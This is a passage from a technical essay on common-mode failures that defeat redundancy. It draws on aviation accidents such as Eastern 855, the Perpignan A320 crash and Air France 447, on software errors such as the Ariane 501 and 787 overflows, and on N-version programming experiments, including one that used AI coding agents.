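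After the accident, experienced DC-10 pilots tried to land without hydraulics in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or touchdown point separately, but virtually never all three together. The NTSB concluded that training would not have enabled the crew to land safely, so the lack of a procedure probably did not decide the outcome. The belief that total hydraulic failure was very unlikely did more harm at the design stage, because the aircraft was built with no other way to move its controls.

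The majority of the investigating board named United's inspection process as the probable cause, because it had missed the crack. One member, Jim Burnett, dissented. He also cited Douglas's failure to allow for fragments flying in random directions, and listed the FAA's certification process as a contributing cause. Burnett's view is more useful for judging redundancy. Better inspection makes a broken disk less likely, but a design that survives one does not depend on inspectors finding every crack.

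### Separation, shut-off valves and fuses

Separating the hydraulic lines reduces the number that one fragment can hit, but this has limits on an aircraft with an engine in the tail, because the lines must reach the tail to move the elevators and rudder. Separation also depends on predicting where fragments will go. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA assumed that a disk would break into three pieces and that only one would enter the aircraft. On flight 232, the damage did not match the predicted angles, possibly because a piece of the disk tilted as it flew out. Manufacturers now use zonal safety and particular risk analyses to look for exposed lines, but these analyses also depend on such predictions.

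Because Douglas could not keep every fragment away from the lines, it added an electrically operated shut-off valve to system 3, ahead of the stabiliser, to retain some fluid after a line broke. When a sensor detects that the fluid in the system's reservoir has dropped below a set level, the valve closes and a light warns the crew. The remaining fluid can still move three of the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and slowly adjust the stabiliser. The FAA ordered airlines to fit the valve to every DC-10 by July 1991.

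With the valve, a break-up of the tail engine causes total hydraulic loss only if the valve also fails to close, provided the forward part of system 3 survives. The minimal cut set therefore now has two members. A valve jammed open can be a latent failure, so the protection it provides depends on how often mechanics test it.

Douglas also offered hydraulic fuses, which some DC-10s could use as an interim measure. A hydraulic fuse blocks a line when fluid flows through it too fast, and the DC-10's fuses closed only when the flow exceeded 15 gallons per minute. If debris pinched a broken line nearly shut, the fluid could escape too slowly to trigger the fuse and still drain the system.

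The valve responds to the fluid level, so it can also catch slow leaks. But a leak anywhere in system 3 can make it cut off that system's power to the tail, even when systems 1 and 2 are working normally. According to the NTSB, the changes also added no protection against wing engine failures that damaged the hydraulics, and nobody knew how vulnerable the aircraft was to such failures.

### Six missing seals on Eastern 855

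NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the failure of the aircraft's three engines to a routine check the night before. The engines had separate oil supplies, and no fragments passed from one engine to another.

Each engine, a Rolls-Royce RB211, had a master chip detector, a magnetic plug that catches metal particles in the oil system. These particles are an early sign that something inside the engine is wearing out or breaking. Two O-ring seals stop oil from leaking past the plug, and either one is enough. If both are missing, oil begins to leak as soon as the engine starts.

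Eastern's mechanics used to remove the detectors about every 90 flight hours. In September 1981, after a meeting about engine failures that included the one over Colts Neck, Rolls-Royce recommended a check about every 25 hours, and Eastern began doing it every 22. The more frequent checks gave earlier warning of a failing engine, but they also gave mechanics about four times as many chances to reinstall a detector wrongly, and mechanics often worked on all three engines in one night.

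Early on 5 May 1983, two mechanics changed the detectors on the L-1011 that would fly from Miami to Nassau. They usually took replacements, with seals already fitted, from a cabinet in the foreman's office. The cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three detectors from the stockroom, which he had never done before. These came in sealed packages tagged as serviceable, and both mechanics assumed that the seals were already fitted. One mechanic installed the detectors on engines 1 and 3 by feel through a small door, and the other worked on engine 2. Neither fitted any of the six seals, although the work card required new ones and one mechanic signed for the whole job.

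The last step was to turn the engines over with their starters and look for leaks. The work card gave no minimum time, and the mechanics turned each engine for about ten seconds. Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to appear.

Nineteen minutes after take-off, the low oil pressure light for engine 2 came on. The captain shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. Within about eight minutes, the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The crew thought this so unlikely that they suspected the gauges, and the captain later put the odds of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions". They asked maintenance staff what the gauges had in common and learned that the oil quantity gauges shared an electrical supply. The crew were right that one shared fault was more likely than three unrelated leaks, but it was in the overnight maintenance rather than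 the gauges.

Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 five minutes later. The aircraft glided for about five minutes with 172 people on board, and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. The crew restarted engine 2 on the third attempt, at 4,000 feet. It had even less oil than the other two, but the early shutdown had protected its bearings from damage. They landed at Miami on that one engine, and nobody was hurt.

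### The independent calculation for three engines

The corresponding tree is simple:

```
Loss of thrust from all engines
└── AND
    ├── Engine 1 stops
    ├── Engine 2 stops
    └── Engine 3 stops
```

For the failure rate, an analyst could have used a figure that the NTSB obtained from Rolls-Royce. In 1982, Eastern's RB211 engines had a basic in-flight shutdown rate of 0.27 per 1,000 flight hours, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Treating this as the rate for each engine on a one-hour flight gives an illustrative result of

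(2.7 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or one total loss of thrust in about 50 billion flight hours. The missing branch is a maintenance error repeated on every engine.

The Rolls-Royce figure left out shutdowns caused by chip detectors, but adding them to each engine's failure rate would have raised the product by less than 4 percent. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. At 22 hours between changes, that is roughly 2.2 million engine hours, during which seven earlier detector problems had led to a shutdown. The extra rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, little more than 1 percent of the rate for all other causes. To change the result much, the analyst would have had to put the error in the tree as a single event that affects all three engines.

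The seals themselves give a second illustration. Before flight 855, four of Eastern's reported incidents since October 1981 involved missing seals, or about four in 100,000 detector changes. If the three engines had been independent, the probability of omitting the seals on all of them in one check would have been

(4 × 10⁻⁵)³ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴

A hundred thousand changes make about 33,000 sets of three, so the chance of even one such check in the whole period was about one in 500 million.

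The omissions were not independent, because they all depended on where the detectors came from. Suppose that on a small fraction *f* of nights the detectors arrive without seals and nobody notices, and that on all other nights the seals are in place. Each engine then lacks its seals on a fraction *f* of nights, and all three lack them on the same nights. This is an extreme version of the bad hours in the two-channel example.

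Assigning two mechanics did not help either, since both had learned from the same routine that detectors came with seals attached. The engine failures were a common mode failure in the strict sense, because all three engines leaked in the same way after the same mistake. The University of Bielefeld's *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure* likewise classes the event as a common mode failure induced by maintenance. But eighteen minutes passed between the first shutdown and the last failure, so an analyst who counted only simultaneous failures might have missed the connection.

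### Twelve earlier incidents

Eastern had 12 incidents of oil loss through chip detectors or their seals in the 20 months before flight 855. The incidents on the NTSB's list fall into four groups.

| Problem | Incidents | Engine shutdowns | Unscheduled landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals missing | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Detector missing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Detector wrongly installed | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Seals leaking, worn or damaged | 3 | 2 | 2 |
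| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 |

None of the earlier incidents led to the shutdown of more than one engine, so they did not directly measure how often all three would fail. They did show that mechanics were repeatedly making the same kinds of mistake on a task they often performed on several engines in one night. The most recent incident, in March 1983, involved missing seals after a check at Miami, where the mechanics also prepared flight 855.

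Eastern responded in December 1981 by requiring mechanics to fit new seals at every check and to turn the engines over to look for leaks. It posted the training notice on a bulletin board, and neither of the mechanics on flight 855 had read it. The general foreman knew that the card required new seals but could not name a mechanic who routinely fitted them. When incidents continued, managers disciplined or retrained the people involved but did not change the procedure.

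The FAA knew about every incident. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), its principal inspector for the airline blamed each one on an individual mechanic and did not check whether other airlines had the same problem. Two of the three other major American operators of the engine had never had a shutdown related to a chip detector. Eastern's mechanics were presumably no more careless than those at other airlines, so the difference suggested a problem in Eastern's system.

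After the accident, Eastern issued detectors with the seals in a separate attached package, so that mechanics would expect to fit the seals. It also required a leak check of at least 30 seconds. By the time the NTSB completed its report in March 1984, Eastern had reported no more shutdowns from this cause. That record covers less than a year, but such shutdowns had previously occurred every few months.

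### Staggered maintenance on twin-engined aircraft

Airlines can also service an aircraft's engines at different times, so that a mistake made during one maintenance visit does not affect all of them. This matters particularly on twin-engined aircraft, where a second engine failure leaves no thrust. For twins flying extended operations (ETOPS), which take them far from a suitable airport, Section 121.374 of the US aviation regulations prohibits airlines from working on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make that system fail.

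If the airline cannot avoid working on both engines, it may use a different mechanic for each or have a second qualified person directly supervise one mechanic. In either case, a qualified person must then test the work. On Eastern 855, two mechanics working on different engines made the same mistake. The test is therefore the more dependable part of the exception, provided it runs long enough to reveal a leak.

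Staggering engine maintenance works because the aircraft flies between one engine's service and the next. Had Eastern's mechanics changed only one detector that night, that engine would have lost its oil through the missing seals within about 35 minutes of running, and the crew would have landed on the other two. Staggering would not have made the mistake less likely, but it would have limited the failure to one engine, as in the twelve earlier incidents.

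Staggered maintenance fails if the defect stays hidden until the other engine is serviced. The effects of missing seals appear on the first flight. If a mechanic leaves out the whole detector, a valve closes behind it and the low-pressure warning may take about five hours to appear. A slowly deteriorating seal could take even longer to detect. Staggering also gives little protection against a mistake that lasts for weeks, such as a wrong instruction in the manual or a faulty batch of parts, if its effects are slow to appear.

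Multiple engines offer no protection against causes outside the aircraft that reach all of them at once. In 1982, British Airways flight 9, a Boeing 747, flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines before the crew restarted them. In 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese after leaving New York, lost nearly all thrust from both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. Engineers can make each engine more tolerant of ash and birds, and airlines can try to keep aircraft away from them.

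## Voting among sensors that are wrong in the same way

Any one of flight 855's engines could keep the aircraft in the air, even if the other two failed. Redundant sensors are harder to use, because a faulty sensor often keeps sending a plausible reading. Flight computers therefore compare the readings and use a rule to choose among them, which engineers call voting.

The accidents in this section involve airspeed and angle of attack. Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes near the nose, measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

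### How a three-sensor voter works

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote. The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 normally use the median of three airspeeds. If the readings are 180, 270 and 272 knots, the median is 270, so the bad reading of 180 does almost no harm. When one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the other two. If those two then diverge, the computers reject both.

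At that point the aircraft switches from "normal law", the set of control rules that stops pilots from stalling it, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection, but the pilots also get a warning that something is wrong.

This scheme assumes that at most one sensor is wrong at a time, and that if two are wrong, they disagree with each other. Suppose that each sensor sticks on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. The probability that at least two stick on the same flight is about

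3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

since there are three possible pairs. If each sticks at a random position within a range of 30 degrees, two stuck sensors agree to within one degree only about one time in 15. The probability of a false majority is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. A shared cause that stuck two sensors at the same angle on one flight in a million would be 500 times as likely.

The factor of 15 is also doubtful. An airliner spends most of a long flight in level cruise at a nearly constant angle of attack, so sensors that stick during cruise stick at nearly the same value, even if the causes are unrelated.

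### Two stuck sensors against one good one

In the following example, sensors A and B are stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and C is correct. The computer rejects any sensor whose reading is more than 3 degrees from the mean of all three. The 3-degree threshold is illustrative.

| True angle (sensor C) | Median | Mean | A's distance from mean | B's distance from mean | C's distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
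| 4° | 4.0° | 4° | 0.2° | 0.2° | 0° |
| 7° | 4.2° | 5° | 0.8° | 1.2° | 2° |
| 10° | 4.2° | 6° | 1.8° | 2.2° | 4° (rejected) |

Two of the three sensors are stuck, one at 3.8 degrees and the other at 4.2. At first all three sensors agree, so nothing reveals the fault. As the true angle rises, the median stops at 4.2 degrees, because it always lies between the two stuck readings. The correct sensor can therefore shift the output by at most 0.4 degrees.

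The rejection test then removes the correct sensor. If two sensors are stuck at about the same value *a* and the third correctly reads *x*, the mean is about (2*a* + *x*)/3. The correct sensor differs from that mean by about two-thirds of the gap between *a* and *x*, and each stuck sensor by about one-third, so the correct sensor crosses the threshold first, here at 8.5 degrees. The computer then averages the two remaining readings, which differ by 0.4 degrees, too little to trigger an alarm.

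A single stuck sensor with no voter would have given an equally wrong output, but a pilot or engineer has more reason to trust a voted value, and the voter has discarded the reading that disagreed with it. A shared cause needs to affect only two of the three sensors to produce this wrong output, whereas flight 855 lost all thrust only because the mistake affected every engine.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

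The stuck readings in the table come from an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the flight was a check of its systems. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), outlines the accident, and Albright (2016) reproduces long extracts from the bureau's final report.

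Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the repainted fuselage with fresh water. The cleaning procedure required covers on the angle-of-attack sensors, which are not designed to withstand jets of fluid, but nobody fitted them. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there. FlightGlobal reported that investigators found at least two of the three sensors had taken in water.

About 20 minutes into the flight, at 32,000 feet, the water froze. Both sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at local angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal for cruise. The monitoring system gave no warning, and the fault stayed latent for about 40 minutes, until the crew tested the protection that should have stopped the aircraft from stalling.

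The programme on which theirs was based called for this test at 14,000 feet. The crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet during an approach, slowing down and waiting for the computers to intervene. The speeds at which the protection should have acted appeared on the pilots' displays, but the computers derived them from the stuck sensors. In level flight, lift depends roughly on the angle of attack multiplied by the square of the speed, so a simplified formula for the limit is

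limit speed = current speed × √(measured angle ÷ limit angle)

With the measured angle fixed, the limit becomes a constant fraction of the current speed. If the fraction were one half, the display would show a limit of 80 knots at 160 knots and 60 knots at 120 knots. The crew could never reach the displayed limit by slowing down. The BEA found that the displayed limits were too low and directly proportional to airspeed.

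The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The BEA took this as evidence that sensor 3 was working, which means the warning did not need a majority. The A330's warning uses the highest valid angle of attack. This rule is sensible for a warning, since a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed stall. It would be a poor rule for a computer that can push the nose down by itself, because one faulty sensor could then force the nose down.

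The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser to its nose-up limit during the slowdown, and nobody moved it back by hand. The stabiliser and the thrust together raised the nose to 57 degrees. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

Two other comparisons could have exposed the fault, and either was more useful than a second vane that had been through the same rinse. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The estimates disagreed, and a message appeared asking the crew to check the weight, but they did not notice it. The test programme listed minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, but nobody read them out. The aircraft slowed through the relevant minimum, 107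 knots, seven seconds before the stall warning.

The two frozen sensors alone did not make the crash inevitable. On an ordinary flight, the crew would have had no reason to slow down until the protection acted, and at 14,000 feet they would have had far more time to recover. The test was dangerous because the crew relied on a protection that the sensors had disabled.

### Lufthansa 1829

Six years later, a similar fault caused the protection to act when it should not have. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. Eight minutes after take-off, at −35 °C, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at an angle of about 4.5 degrees.

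The angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft speeds up. Near 31,000 feet, that angle had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the false reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the captain pulled back on the control stick and levelled it at about 27,000 feet.

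During the descent, the computers rejected the air data unit connected to sensor 3 because its angle of attack differed too much from the others. According to the case summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, sensor 3 was not frozen. The false majority also misled technicians on the ground. A fault message pointed to sensor 3, and they first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew did so without effect, since the flight control computers were already ignoring it. The technicians then realised from the individual readings that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. Nearly an hour after the descent, the crew switched off unit 2, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. They no longer had to hold the stick back and landed safely.

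Airbus responded with a procedure for crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened again. Airbus warned that otherwise even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Removing redundancy was safer here because the computers could then no longer form a majority. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory on 9 December 2014.

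An examination of the sensors at their manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. EASA still ordered airlines to replace angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family. Its directive, *Navigation*, cites the blockage of two probes on an A321. The FAA also required airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect others and test their heating.

Software can look for a stuck sensor without relying on a vote. In another directive for the A320 family, the FAA required new flight control software with better monitoring for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. One possible check is whether a reading stays constant while the aircraft manoeuvres. This could expose two stuck sensors that agree perfectly, but it would work less well in steady cruise, when a working sensor's reading also barely changes.

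### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. Each of its three airspeed systems had its own pitot probe, but all three probes passed through the same cloud. This was an extreme case of "bad hours", periods when shared conditions make several channels more likely to fail.

Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a pitot probe, so no visible ice builds up there. Some crystals enter the tube, and if they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they obstruct it. The measured pressure then falls towards that of still air. On an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet, a blockage could make an actual speed of 272 knots appear as 97. The probe recovers when there are fewer crystals, usually within a minute or two.

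On Air France 447, the airspeed probes were wrong during the same minute but gave different readings. The computers therefore detected the conflict instead of accepting a false speed, whereas the computers on the aircraft near Perpignan had accepted a false angle. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's description of a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds". The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft entered alternate law.

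*A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, a summary of the accident, reports that the left-hand display gave false readings for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for up to 61. Meanwhile, one of the two co-pilots at the controls pitched the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

When no trustworthy majority remained, the voter did what its designers intended and left the crew to handle the problem. The safety of the design then depended on two surprised pilots flying by hand at night without reliable airspeeds. Similar icing had already affected other A330s. In *Question écrite n° 63493*, a question to the French transport minister, Wojciechowski describes the inconsistent data that Air France had recorded from its Thales AA probes as generally brief and without consequence for the flight. Such a record shows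 that crews usually cope, but also that several probes could fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

If all three probes had iced up at the same rate, their readings would have agreed, and comparing them would not have detected the icing. As a separate check for this, the A330's computers switch to alternate law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which is too fast for a real change in cruise. A slower fall shared by all the probes could pass both checks.

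After the accident, Airbus issued a recommendation on the probes. Replacing every probe with a better model reduces the chance of blockage in a given cloud but leaves identical probes in the same air. Airbus also describes an airspeed estimate that its aircraft's computers calculate mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight and flap position. The computers can use it to check the remaining speed sources when others fail. The estimate does not need pitot probes, but it needs working angle-of-attack sensors, which ice had already blocked in pairs on the two A320-family aircraft.

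### Five speed sources on the A350

The newer Airbus A350 compares five sources of airspeed. Three come from the main air data units and one from the standby instruments, which have their own pitot probe. The fifth is a backup speed that needs no pitot probe. The computers derive it from angle of attack and weight at lower speeds, and from pressure sensors in the engines at higher speeds. The aircraft stays in normal law with at least three valid sources and enters alternate law with two.

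BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) describes how this arrangement behaved on 28 May 2023. An A350 with 323 people on board was returning to Osaka with a faulty weather radar when its radome, the hollow nose cone that covers the radar antenna, collapsed. The damage disturbed the air reaching the probes behind it. The probes' errors changed with the aircraft's angle of attack and flap setting, and the control system switched repeatedly between normal and alternate law as air data sources dropped out and became valid again.

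The pilots eventually disconnected the autopilot and selected the backup speed on one side. One of them flew by hand while another compared the displays with a table of pitch and thrust settings, and they landed safely. Airbus had left this table out of the immediate procedure for unreliable airspeed because it considered its use highly improbable on the A350. The final-approach table also stopped at 210 tonnes, but the aircraft weighed about 248 tonnes.

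Like the makers of the DC-10, Airbus had relied on redundancy and given less attention to what crews would need if it failed. The A350's four pitot-based sources near the nose offered less protection than their number suggested, but its redundancy was still considerably better than the DC-10's because the fifth source used different measurements.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, also began with false angle-of-attack readings, but they had a different cause. The automatic function that pushed the nose down, called MCAS, used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so there was no vote for a shared cause to defeat.

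On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed just after take-off. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the French bureau attributed this to an impact, most likely with a bird. The right sensor still worked, so a simple comparison of the two, which Boeing later added, could have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading.

Comparing sensors protects well against a single faulty one. It would not have helped the A320 near Perpignan, where the two frozen sensors agreed to within half a degree. Anyone assessing a function that relies on this comparison therefore has to ask how many sensors it uses and, separately, what could make them wrong together.

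### No standard figure for severe icing

As with the engine break-up on flight 232, an analyst who adds severe icing to a fault tree needs to know how often it occurs and how likely it is to make the probes fail together.

The FAA's table of accepted probabilities gives 10⁻² per flight hour for encounters with the large supercooled drops covered by one part of the icing rules. It lists "No accepted standard data" for icing beyond the conditions in which the aircraft is certified to fly, and for the probability of meeting a specific combination of drop size and temperature on a given flight.

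The result can depend heavily on the missing figure, which is how often aircraft meet the conditions that make the probes fail together. Suppose that severe icing makes them fail together one time in ten. If an aircraft meets such icing once in 1,000 flight hours, the probability of joint failure is 10⁻⁴ per hour. If it does so once in a million hours, the probability is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An analyst cannot choose between these answers using only the reliability of each probe in ordinary conditions.

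Where the table gives no figure, a manufacturer must use a probability of 1 or justify a lower one. The probability that severe icing makes the probes fail together is also hard to estimate. Multiplying the probes' ordinary failure rates does not give this probability, and icing-tunnel tests give it only for the kinds of ice the tunnel can reproduce.

The frequency of frozen angle-of-attack sensors was no easier to establish. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU received several analyses of how often individual sensors had stuck at a constant value in airline flight data. The analyses used different algorithms, which the BFU did not fully know, and in March 2015 it was still working out how likely a similar incident was.

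## Design errors shared by redundant computers, and how far diversity helps

The computers that compare an aircraft's sensor readings are redundant too, so that another can take over if one fails. This protects well against broken hardware, because two identical circuit boards rarely fail at about the same time. But software does not wear out; an error in a program is present in every copy from delivery, and every copy goes wrong when it receives the input that triggers the error.

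### Copies of one program

Copies of a program that start from the same internal state and receive the same input produce the same output. If channel A's output is wrong, channel B's is wrong as well, so P(B given A) = 1. The AND gate then yields P(A) instead of P(A) × P(B), and adding more copies does not reduce that probability.

Boeing found such an error in the 787 during laboratory testing, and in 2015 the FAA issued a directive about it. Each of the four generators on the engines has its own control unit. A software counter in the unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and sent the unit into a fail-safe mode. If an airline had switched on all four units together and left them on, all four would have shut down together, whatever the phase of flight, and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating-current power. The interval matches a 32-bit signed counter of hundredths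 of a second:

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

Suppose hardware faults disable each unit once in 10,000 hours. For a one-hour flight, the AND gate gives a probability of (10⁻⁴)⁴ = 10⁻¹⁶ that all four units fail, but on the flight that passes the 248-day mark the probability is 1. The FAA required airlines to switch the power off periodically, which reset the counters. Starting the units on different days would also have separated the shutdowns, much as staggered maintenance separates the effects of a mechanic's mistake.

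The best-known case is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and movement, had identical hardware and software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes how a number overflowed in the active unit, which shut itself down as designed. The backup had already shut down for the same reason.

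The program came from the Ariane 4. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded that limit. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the decision to shut down to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit is reasonable when a circuit breaks, since the same circuit in the other unit is probably fine, but it doesn't help when both units have the same software error.

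Such failures can occur even after long service. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and braked manually, stopping about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another event of this type. That is a rate of roughly 10⁻⁷ per flight. A fault tree that treated the three computers as independent would have given a far lower rate.

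One partial remedy, called data diversity, is to give the copies different inputs, for example from sensors in different places on the airframe. It helps when only a rare, exact combination of values triggers the error, because the copies are then unlikely to receive that combination at the same time. But working sensors on the same aircraft report nearly the same values. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft on which every computer failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted until the computers restarted, and the pilot did not notice. Rearranging the airspeed sensors would not have prevented the failure, because every computer would still have received readings that passed through the speed of sound.

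### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, in an update reposted as ATC News' *Airbus provides update on deployment of A320 Family precautionary fleet measures* (2025). FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, but the agency expected only about 550 of them to need the change.

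The suspect unit was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two on each A320 that control pitch and roll. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order of November 2025, identifies the affected design as the ELAC B with software version L104. An aircraft with two L104 units therefore had the same weakness in both, and shared it with every other aircraft in the affected group. Airlines had to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight, though EASA later accepted other suitable units as well.

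That is a common mode error, but it need not cause a common mode failure. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains the mechanism that Airbus suspected, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a single bit. The particle does not affect the other computer's memory, so two units with the same weakness would usually go wrong at different times. The 787's counters, by contrast, all reached their limit together. A solar storm raises the rate of upsets in both units at once, so it is another source of bad hours, but it does not make them fail at the same moment.

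The available evidence suggests a problem in one computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report to the FAA, which names ELAC 2 as the cause. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the uncontrolled pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Neither account reports the loss of both ELACs. On this evidence, the redundancy was not defeated, although the NTSB was still investigating in May 2026.

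The recall was still justified, because a second computer protects mainly against losing the first, and less against a wrong command that takes effect before the second can step in. One computer alone could cause EASA's worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement violent enough to exceed the airframe's strength. Each A320 flight computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, and declares a failure only if the two differ by more than a threshold for a set time. Such a delay could let a brief wrong movement through, but EASA's directive does not explain how the command got past the monitor. Daniels, who helped write the industry's software standard, suspects that L104 added a function the other channel did not check, but calls this a guess.

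Storing extra copies of data can protect software against flipped bits. In the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program restored it from the others. This works because the damage is random. It would not have helped Ariane 501, where all three copies of the overflowing number would have been too large.

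### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Identical programs share their errors, so one remedy is to write different ones. In 1978 Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating, and a voter takes the majority of the programs' outputs. As with three sensors, the expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

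Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions, all in Pascal, of a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification set 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each version had its own set, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults.

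Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared them with a reference program. Each output had 241 bits, and an output with any wrong bit counted as a failure. From each version's failure rate, they calculated how many inputs would make two or more versions fail if the failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number as 127 and the observed number as 1,255, about ten times as many. As many as eight versions failed on the same input.

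Later analysis by the same team found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in particular geometric calculations, accounted for most of the shared failures. The students had made similar mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other.

### Replies to the experiment

Critics objected that the programmers were students, that all the versions were written in one language from one specification, and that the development process was weaker than N-version programming calls for. Shape of Code notes that later human studies had much lower error rates, which suggests that inexperience inflated the number of failures in 1986, but a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining errors independent. Van der Meulen and Revilla analysed more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website in 2006. Ashmore and colleagues report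 that this study found more diverse faults among programs in different languages, but that the benefit of using several versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable.

Hatton replied differently, accepting that the failures were correlated but arguing that several versions could still be worth having. Knight and Leveson's result is compatible with this, because they tested whether failures were independent, and voting can help even when they are not.

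AI coding agents, which write and correct programs largely on their own, now make such experiments easier to run. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) combined five agent systems, 23 models and three languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 never failed on a million random inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on about 115 of those inputs, but the researchers observed 429.

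One very poor version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of the expected overlap and so makes that ratio of 3.7 look milder than the tenfold excess of 1986. Among the Pascal programs alone, the observed count was 419 and the expected count was 2.7.

Programs written in Pascal, Python and Rust all shared the most common mistake. Two of the conditions require finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through the points has a radius of 4.25. With a radius limit of 3, a faulty version wrongly concludes that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and this calculation is hard but clearly defined.

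They also evaluated every possible group of three versions under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. This supports Hatton, but independent versions with the same failure rates would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per group.

The remaining failures seem to come almost entirely from one cluster. Suppose that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups contain at least two of those versions, and the average over all groups is

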